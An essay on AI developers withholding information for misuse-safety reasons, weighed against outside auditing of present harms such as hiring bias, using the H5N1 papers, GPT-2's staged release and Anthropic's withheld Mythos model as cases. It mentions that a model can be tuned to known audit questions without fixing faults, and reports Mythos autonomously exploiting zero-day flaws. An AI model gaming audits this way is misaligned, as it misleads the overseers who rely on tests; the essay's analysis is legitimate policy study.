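# Secrecy justified by catastrophic misuse of AI, and what it costs outside accountability for present harms

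## What is kept secret, from whom, and for what stated reasons

Companies that build artificial intelligence keep much about their systems secret, as do the governments that test or use them. One reason they give is the risk of catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems. They argue that nobody should publish details that could help someone do this. But other people may need the same details to investigate present harms, which are those AI systems already cause, chiefly discrimination, privacy violations and harm to workers. The two concerns are often treated separately. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than thirty countries, covers biological and cyber misuse at length but leaves out bias and privacy, which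 the first edition included.

Even when a developer publishes neither a chatbot's training data nor the methods used to test it, a researcher can still do a lot to find out whether the chatbot treats some groups differently when employers use it to screen job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants each, for some 6,000 real US job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. For each applicant, the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes 2.12 percentage points more often for the White names. Of the thirteen later models, none significantly favoured the White names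 and nine significantly favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap changed direction because developers changed the later stages of training. This explanation fits the pattern, but they had no way to check it. They also tested models under their own instructions, not the hiring products that companies build on those models, so an applicant rejected by one of these products would learn little from the study about her own case.

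### What a developer can withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 pieces of information that the developer of a large general-purpose model could disclose, and scores thirteen companies against that list. The average score was about 41. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, at least if it sells mainly to other companies. The average a year earlier was 58, but part of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues had since replaced more than half of the items and tightened others.

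Most of what a developer can withhold falls under one of these headings:

- The model itself. Using it shows an outsider how it behaves. Some models never leave the company, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell.
- The model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model, and can study how it arrives at an output.
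- The design, meaning the model's size, structure and training method. This tells an outsider what kind of system it is and where the developer took shortcuts. Six of the thirteen companies scored nothing on basic information of this sort.
- The training data. They show whose writing, pictures or personal records went into the model, and which groups they misrepresent. Eight companies disclosed nothing about the data's size or make-up.
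- The labelling work, in which paid people write and rate examples for the model to learn from. The instructions show what the developer told them to reward. Their pay, location and protections show how it treats them.
- Test methods and results. These reveal whether the developer looked for a particular harm, how it looked and what it found. Developers usually publish a selection in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Four of the thirteen companies published the results of risk tests when they released their model, and only IBM did so in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.
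- Research papers, which let other scientists check a method and build on it.
- Usage records, which show who uses the model and for what, including whether anyone uses it to screen job applicants at all.
- Incident records, which show what has already gone wrong and how often.

Information may be missing from the public record because no one collected it, rather than because someone is keeping it secret. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time do not exist. When a developer publishes no results on hiring bias, outsiders cannot tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and withheld a bad result.

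### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

People who audit AI systems distinguish between kinds of access. With black-box access, which Gao and colleagues had, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect a model's weights and internal workings, and usually retrain it as an experiment. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) added the term outside-the-box access for access to facts about how people made and used a system, such as the training data, the labelling instructions and the results of internal tests.

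*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual system, however it works internally, and because auditors can easily repeat the queries. But auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

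White-box access helps auditors find faults that nobody thought to ask about. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but with the weights she can check whether the model's internal state contains information about the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of transcripts, because the model can't tailor its answers to politics it has no information about.

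Neither kind would tell Gao and colleagues what the developers changed between 2023 and 2024. For that they would need outside-the-box access. Suppose a developer had its examples rated by an unrepresentative group of people. An auditor who knows this also knows which biases to test for first, and can trace a bias back to that decision once she finds it. An auditor with the weights does not automatically get such facts, since white-box access typically leaves out the training data. (The boundary is a little untidy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as part of white-box access, and Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box.)

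### Secret from whom

Little of this is secret from every outsider, and the word means something different for each audience.

Anything a developer has not published is secret from the general public. California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the summaries are meant to let copyright holders, privacy advocates and critical researchers verify whether a company protected their interests. Orr doubts that the summaries achieve this while the practices and reasoning behind the data stay hidden.

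Some researchers can get more through vetted access, which a developer or public body grants only to applicants whose identity, purpose or security it has checked. The material stays secret from researchers whose applications fail or who have nowhere to apply. Tiered access gives different groups different amounts of information, or different powers to use a model. Only Amazon and IBM told Wan and colleagues whether they gave outsiders special access, and to how many.

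Outside evaluators whom developers contract to test their models may see a great deal but be allowed to disclose very little of it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what such evaluators can publish because they worry about exposing trade secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly the month before that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

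Regulators can hold material that the public has no right to see. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The office also collects reports of critical safety incidents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), state officials decide whether to share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, and journalists cannot obtain them under the state's public records act.

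In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents, often on condition that the other side shows them to nobody else. Information stays secret from a court mostly because no one has sued over it, or because a judge has ruled it irrelevant or protected.

The developer may also redact a document for any of these audiences, removing part of it before publishing it or handing it over. The audiences need different information, so no single report will serve them all. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that test scores may be useful to an AI researcher but mean little to a policymaker, and that civil society groups need to know about effects on people.

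### The stated reasons

Six reasons for withholding come up again and again, though companies state some of them more readily than others.

The term information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, because the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The strength of this reason for secrecy in a given case depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a disclosure adds beyond what is already possible with information and tools available elsewhere. For example, reprinting a page from a common textbook adds almost no risk.

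One stated reason for secrecy is protection against theft or attack. It applies to details that may be harmless in themselves but would help someone steal the weights, break into the developer's computers or get round a model's safeguards. Another is national security, where the claim is that disclosure would damage a state's defence, its intelligence work or its position against rivals.

A trade secret is information the law protects because its secrecy gives it commercial value and its owner takes steps to keep it secret. A company that publishes its method therefore loses that protection. Legal exposure is the risk that a disclosure will give someone grounds or evidence for a lawsuit. Companies have little reason to state this concern publicly, but Wan and colleagues infer that copyright suits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that a published list of risks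 could help a customer who later sues over one of them.

Users' privacy is the most straightforward of the six stated reasons. Usage records contain what people typed, sometimes about their health or about other people, so a developer that published them raw would itself cause one of the present harms.

These reasons belong to different kinds of secrecy. Information hazards and national security are reasons for secrecy for safety, which withholds information that could help someone do serious damage. Secrecy for profit applies when release would cost the developer money by helping a rival or a plaintiff. Protection against theft can serve either purpose or both. Casper and colleagues observe that a leak could compromise a developer's trade secrets and could also endanger the public if it made misuse possible. Withholding records to protect the privacy of the users in them serves neither purpose.

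Developers also keep some information secret without giving a reason, such as when they leave an item out of a system card. Their silence does not prove a bad motive (one company declined to take part in the transparency index because its staff were too busy), but it leaves outsiders with no stated reason to examine.

Several of these reasons can apply to the same document. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers can use system cards as the reports that SB 53 requires, and may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size and training data out of its 2023 report on the model. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate reasons to disclose little about training data, but add that this can also conceal the use of copyrighted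 or unlicensed material.

### Finding out, publishing, obtaining a correction

Outside accountability means that people who do not answer to the developer can find out what a system does, publish their findings, and obtain a correction or remedy. Secrecy can stop them at any of these steps.

The researcher studying the hiring chatbot cannot answer her question if the developer sells the product only to employers and she cannot get an account. She gets a partial answer if she measures a gap but cannot trace its cause. A contracted evaluator who has read the internal test results may already know the answer but have signed away the right to publish it. Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews. The information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which, according to Reuters,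 leads to arguments and redactions.

Correcting a model takes someone with the power to do it, and usually some evidence about the cause. The developer can retrain the model once it knows what is wrong, but if it won't, a regulator or a court may have to force it. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software, which most of the largest US companies use, discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Such claims are hard to win. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI are difficult to trace to particular design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

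A regulator who reads a confidential report on an AI system might order a repair that the public never hears about. Future applicants would benefit, but people the system had already turned down would have no reason to suspect that they had a claim.

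## The argument that publication can enable a catastrophe

Anyone who withholds information about an AI system to prevent a catastrophe relies on five claims, whether or not they spell them out:

1. The information would help someone cause mass harm.
2. That person could not easily get it elsewhere.
3. Publishing it would help attackers more than it would help the people who defend against them.
4. Withholding it would keep it from attackers for a useful length of time.
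5. The loss from withholding it is smaller than the harm avoided.

The argument needs all five premises, and a developer who shows that a document describes something dangerous has established only the first. Most of the thinking about these premises comes from fields such as biology, nuclear engineering and computer security, where researchers argued about what to publish long before chatbots became a concern.

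### How information helps an attacker

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad. It covers both the risk that a terrorist will learn to make a weapon and the risk to a firm that a rival will learn its methods, which Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard. A developer can therefore correctly call a document an information hazard without giving any safety reason for withholding it.

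Bostrom also sorts hazards by the form the information takes. Four of these forms matter here:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. The closest thing in AI is a model's weights.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A capable reader may need only the idea, or only the news that someone has made it work.
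- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for one that will succeed. A published list of the worst weaknesses shortens the search.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as a person's conduct or the way a group organises its work.

Redaction works better on some of these hazards than on others. An editor can cut a genetic sequence from a paper, but readers still learn the idea if the title states the result. Clumsy secrecy can make an attention hazard worse, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

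One objection to premise 1 is that a document rarely contains everything an attack needs. The attacker also has to find the document, understand it, and obtain materials, money and skills that no paper supplies. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the capacity to absorb and apply research, and someone who lacks it gains nothing from publication. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every technical detail as enough for an attack. But some people will lack only what is published, and who they are depends on what that is. A scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled groups that could not quite reach it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help those that cannot afford to train a model.

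### What publication adds

Premise 2 is about marginal risk, which is how much publication raises the probability of a successful attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has a 3 in 10,000 chance of succeeding if a developer withholds a paper and a 4 in 10,000 chance if it publishes. The marginal risk is 1 in 10,000. A developer who cited 4 in 10,000 as the danger of publishing would overstate it fourfold.

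Shevlane and Dafoe address the same question by asking whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it, learning it from other attackers or reading someone else's paper. They conclude that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A state with its own weapons scientists may be too capable to fall in this zone, and a lone amateur may not be capable enough. So a developer can't dismiss the risk just by pointing out that a foreign government could make the same discovery, because there may be many less capable groups that couldn't.

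The usual objection to premise 2 is that the information is already on the internet, or that another laboratory will publish it within months. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision, because every laboratory can say it about every other. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This seems right for setting norms for future work but too strong for material that is already public, since nobody can recall it and a laboratory that withholds its own copy gives up the benefits of publishing while preventing little harm. Attention hazards are the exception, because a document that gathers scattered public facts and shows which of them matter can add risk even if every fact in it is old.

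### When disclosure favours attack and when it favours defence

Defenders read publications too, which is the main argument for openness in computer security. That argument has led to a standard procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first privately tells the company that makes it. The company writes a patch, and then the researcher publishes, often after only about a month.

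Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Users' computers often install it automatically over the internet, and a fix to a website takes effect at once. Secrecy would deny attackers little, because finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery and they might well have found it without help.

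Few of these conditions hold for pathogens. Nobody can send an update to the human immune system, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (there is still no vaccine for HIV). A paper on how to make a new virus may therefore help an attacker without giving defenders any way to respond. The balance changes if researchers can develop a treatment in reasonable time. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but does not help anyone build a better bunker.

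In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, the danger of publishing a weakness depends on whether defenders already knew of it, how many more people will work on it once they hear, whether a remedy exists, and what it would cost to apply that remedy everywhere. The cost alone can decide the matter. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

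When OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and so did some critics who argued for publishing at once. Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy misled both. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to get money out of his company. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Automatic detection also has limits. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could learn to spot it, found that articles that had got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused makes people less safe in a significant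 fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing in computer security.

That conclusion averages over very different dangers. If a model might find flaws in software, defenders can patch the software, so a short delay followed by disclosure makes sense. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, defenders mostly have no equivalent fix. A developer that cites "misuse" in general has not said which danger it means. Shevlane and Dafoe also weigh only the security effects of publishing and leave out its other benefits, though they mention that openness gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are doing, which is needed to hold the laboratories to account. So even where publication favours attackers, we still have to make the comparison in premise 5.

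### When many people hold the same secret

A developer can keep information from attackers only as long as everyone else who has it keeps quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is difficult even if they all mean well. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, each takes it if she judges that it would do more good than harm. Their judgements vary because nobody judges perfectly. One approval is enough, so in effect the most optimistic person decides, and the group acts more often than it should. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

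Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory holding it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish (the figures are again invented). If any one of them publishes, the others can no longer keep the finding secret. With one laboratory, the chance of publication is 5 per cent. With ten that judge independently, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and with fifty it is about 92 per cent. Real laboratories read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and the chance would rise more slowly as laboratories were added.

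Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. Those who hold the information might decide jointly, talk before acting or defer to what the rest believe. There are good reasons to be wary of this principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that afflicts agents of every kind. Someone who knows about the curse can correct for it, for instance by asking why nobody else has published yet. A rule that stopped reckless publication by asking everyone to conform would also stop an employee who wants to reveal, against her colleagues' judgement, that her company hid a fault.

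The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block publication. If a company's lawyers, security staff and executives can each strike a passage from a report, the most pessimistic of them decides, and the company will withhold more than it should. This reversed version may describe how system cards are drafted better than the original does.

Premise 4 requires only a useful delay, however, and a delay can be useful even if the secret eventually gets out. At a meeting described in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study of research that could serve both good and harmful ends, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale proposed "slowing down access to dangerous information temporarily" as an alternative to immediate free access. How useful the delay is depends on what people do with it. A few months may be enough if a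 vaccine or a patch is on the way, but if nobody is working on a defence, the delay only postpones the attack.

### Weighing a small chance of a vast loss

Premise 5 compares two losses, and the simplest way to compare them is to multiply the size of each by its probability. The numbers in this example are all invented. A developer has a report on how it tested a model. If it publishes the report, outside researchers will discover that hospital software built on the model underrates how ill Black patients are. If it doesn't, the fault will go unnoticed and three patients will certainly die. But the report might also help someone carry out a biological attack:

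- The chance that someone makes a serious attempt that the report could help with is 1 in 100.
- The chance that the report turns such an attempt from a failure into a success is 1 in 1,000.
- The chance that withholding the report keeps it from the attacker in time is 1 in 2.
- A successful attack kills one million people.

Withholding the report saves 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 5 lives on average and loses 3, so the developer should withhold it. If most of what the attacker needs is available elsewhere, and the report makes the difference only 1 time in 10,000, withholding saves half a life on average and still loses 3, so the developer should publish. The decision depends on how likely the report is to make the difference, which nobody knows how to measure. The National Academies wrote in the same 2017 study that people deciding whether to publish a paper know which outcome they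 want to avoid, but not how probable it is.

With a larger catastrophe, the probability hardly seems to matter. If the attack could kill all eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it by withholding amounts to eight lives saved on average, still more than three. If we also count the people who would never be born, say ten thousand trillion of them, a one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to 10,000 lives on average. However many patients the hospital software harms, a large enough possible loss will always outweigh them.

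Critics object that a calculation like this could justify any secrecy. Nobody can show that a document has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of contributing to the end of the world, whether it describes a pathogen or the wages of the people who label data. The same reasoning could also make publication an overwhelming duty, because a published document might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the scientist who prevents the catastrophe. Since the possible loss is vast on both sides and there is no evidence about either probability, people can use the calculation to support whichever answer they started with.

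Supporters of withholding can accept all this and still keep their argument, as long as they give up probabilities that have no basis. Precautions against an unlikely disaster are sensible if there is some account of how it would happen. The usual requirement is a specific threat model that states who would carry out the attack, what they can already do, which missing step the document would supply, and why defenders could not respond in time. A critic can then check each part. If the developer cannot say which step a document supplies, it has no estimate of the risk.

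The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, used roughly this kind of test. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board said scientists should be free to communicate their research unless someone could directly misuse it to pose a "significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety. It allowed a second exception for risks so great that no amount of benefit could justify them, and the critics' problem applies to that exception.

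Good threat models are also scarce. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that most scenarios don't define the "adversary" or the "malevolent purposes" well, so people with different knowledge understand these terms differently. But a detailed account of how an attack would work is itself an attention hazard. A developer may have to show it to a few trusted reviewers and publish only their conclusions, which leaves everyone else relying on the reviewers.

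### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The board drew up its test while reviewing two papers on H5N1 bird flu. About 60 per cent of the people known to have caught this virus had died, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. In 2011 two teams with US government funding reported altering it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison his to *Nature*.

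The White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the US health department asked the NSABB for advice. The board had no legal authority to stop publication or demand changes, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members, who feared a pandemic worse than that of 1918, called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

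The board still wanted some people to have the details, because health officials could use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government therefore promised to build a secure system of vetted access, which would give the full papers to people with a legitimate need. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, both journals agreed in principle to remove the details on condition that the government set up this system. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues paused this line of research to give everyone time. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

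The access plan failed within about three months. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They could not determine who would run the system, what the criteria for access would be, or how the details would stay confidential once laboratories and health agencies worldwide had them. Some also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results.

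US export controls were a further obstacle. They restrict sending weapons-related information abroad but exempt basic research that is shared openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the two teams lost this exemption once they agreed to limit access. They could no longer discuss the work freely with colleagues overseas, who were among the people the plan was meant to serve. When the board met again at the end of March, it needed special licences from the US and Dutch governments before its foreign experts could read the new drafts, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies. Imperiale, who sat on the board, said officials had told them that sharing with only some people would not be possible, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

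The board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's methods and data, after some clarifications. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also cited new evidence from the wild suggesting that the details would help surveillance, and said that withholding them could damage the international cooperation on which pandemic preparation depends. Countries had only recently agreed, after years of negotiation, to share their flu samples in return for a share of the benefits. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits of publishing, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

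It is hard to say how far the board had reassessed the danger and how far it was responding to the loss of its preferred option. Fouchier had explained his results more clearly, but Erasmus later said that the methods and results in the paper had not changed. Opponents of publication thought it might cause a pandemic, while supporters thought secrecy might leave the world unprepared for one, so neither side could win the argument just by pointing to how bad a pandemic would be.

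*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government insisted on an export licence. He resisted at first, but according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he risked up to six years in prison if he published without one. He applied for and got the licence, and *Science* published the paper on 21 June. Erasmus went to court over the principle and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so the courts left the principle undecided.

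The argument continued after publication. In CIDRAP's *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012), Anthony Fauci, director of the US institute that had funded the work, said the benefits far outweighed the risk of malicious use because open publication draws in people from unexpected fields. Michael Osterholm, one of the board's dissenters, still thought officials should have shared the details only with those who needed them. "I think we punted on this," he said. The biosecurity specialist Eric Toner worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning laboratories repeating the experiments, because each additional laboratory increased the chance of an accidental escape.

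The secrecy of the review did the board some harm. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, describes leaks, reporting errors and confident commentary from people who had never read the manuscripts. The members could not respond because they had sworn to keep the proceedings confidential.

The board then called for a permanent way of sharing sensitive results with selected people. In 2012, *Nature* adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or distributing them selectively. Its editor, Philip Campbell, argued that redaction stops other scientists from checking and building on the work, and that nobody had settled who would hold the missing data or decide who could see it.

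Such disputes have been rare. Harris (2016), a researcher at the University of Maryland, counted only six manuscripts that the US government had asked the board to review in more than a decade. She also describes a redaction made without a global system for access to the withheld information. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two articles on a new type of botulinum toxin that the available antisera could not treat. The authors agreed to omit the genetic sequence, and readers still learned that the toxin existed.

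## Two models held back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

The bird flu dispute was about the methods in two papers. In February 2019 OpenAI held back a whole language model, GPT-2, because people might misuse it, and in April 2026 Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public in the seven years between. OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2. Anthropic has since sold Mythos-class models with safeguards to the public, but still vets anyone who wants one without them.

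### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and explained the decision to hold it back. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and it sometimes wrote about impossible things such as fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and send spam. These are real harms, but none is a catastrophe of the kind a pathogen could cause.

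OpenAI published a technical paper and a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could build the same model, so it expected only to gain time.

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before going on. It also began sharing the unpublished sizes with research partners. Two of them, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the sizes. OpenAI gave their scores when it released the full model:

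| Size (parameters) | Released in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

By this measure, holding back the largest version for three months after August did little to protect readers. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the model. The difference was small partly because readers who noticed mistakes in a story often explained them away, so a less accurate model could be nearly as convincing.

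Other results were less reassuring. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it then produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but it had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

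In OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how the company looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and the people talking seemed to understand little of the technology. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, which makes it a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

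The monitoring can't show whether the delay worked or GPT-2 was harmless all along. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it also could not detect what states or skilled criminal groups were doing.

The secret did not last nine months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich who had planned to publish his replica changed his mind after talking to other researchers, but two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. This is the outcome we would expect from the unilateralist's curse. Solaiman and colleagues accept that staged release mainly affects people of low or moderate skill. The delay was real for those people, since they could not have trained such a model themselves, but they also seemed the least able to do anything with it.

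### What outsiders could test, and when

Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement. Many thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. VentureBeat reported a more substantial objection from Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia. She argued that withholding the model would do little to stop malicious people from copying it, because the ideas were already public, and would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources. Replications over the next six months support at least her first point, since groups with money and expertise built their own GPT-2 while everyone else had to wait.

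The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement but had not offered it to academics. The public therefore got headlines about a robot apocalypse, and independent researchers could not study the risks OpenAI had named or look for remedies. The EFF also thought OpenAI's case for secrecy was weak because it listed possible misuses in bullet points without really assessing how likely each was. It said OpenAI should have given academics full access and consulted others before withholding the model, but it did not say that withholding the model was wrong.

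OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever, and that AI research could continue only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told critics that the company was not confident the good uses would outnumber the bad.

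In its announcement, OpenAI gave "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" as its reason for withholding GPT-2. Bias, a present harm, was therefore part of the case for secrecy, but outsiders needed the model to find out how biased it was. OpenAI ran its own tests, which it described as "not comprehensive", and found, for example, that GPT-2 strongly associated the word "criminal" with men. One of its four partners, the University of Oregon, was developing a set of inputs for probing bias but had not finished it when OpenAI released the last version. None of the partners was studying privacy or labour.

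Researchers outside the partnerships worked with what OpenAI had released. One team showed that the smallest version could write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon, and the Grover team tried its detector on the two smallest. From May, anyone could also download about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four sizes at each of several settings. Researchers could use these samples to count how often the model linked a word with a group, but not to run a test like the one Gao and colleagues ran on hiring. Those outside the partnerships could not give the full model their own inputs, retrain it or examine its internal workings until OpenAI published the weights in November.

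The delay probably did little harm to bias research. OpenAI found no significant difference in gender, race or religious bias between the two largest versions, so a researcher who tested the one released in August would have learned most of what she could have learned from the full model. Preference for some languages over others did change with size. But OpenAI made these comparisons itself, and nobody outside the partnerships could have checked them before the full release. OpenAI never released all the training data. It published a subset of the text and a list of the 1,000 websites that had contributed most.

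### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic named a more specific danger. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to a program's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, and then exploit them without human help. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, quotes the company's comparison of Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment.

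On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. They could use it only for cybersecurity. This approach applies coordinated disclosure to a whole model, and it suits software flaws better than it suited fake news, a concern with GPT-2.

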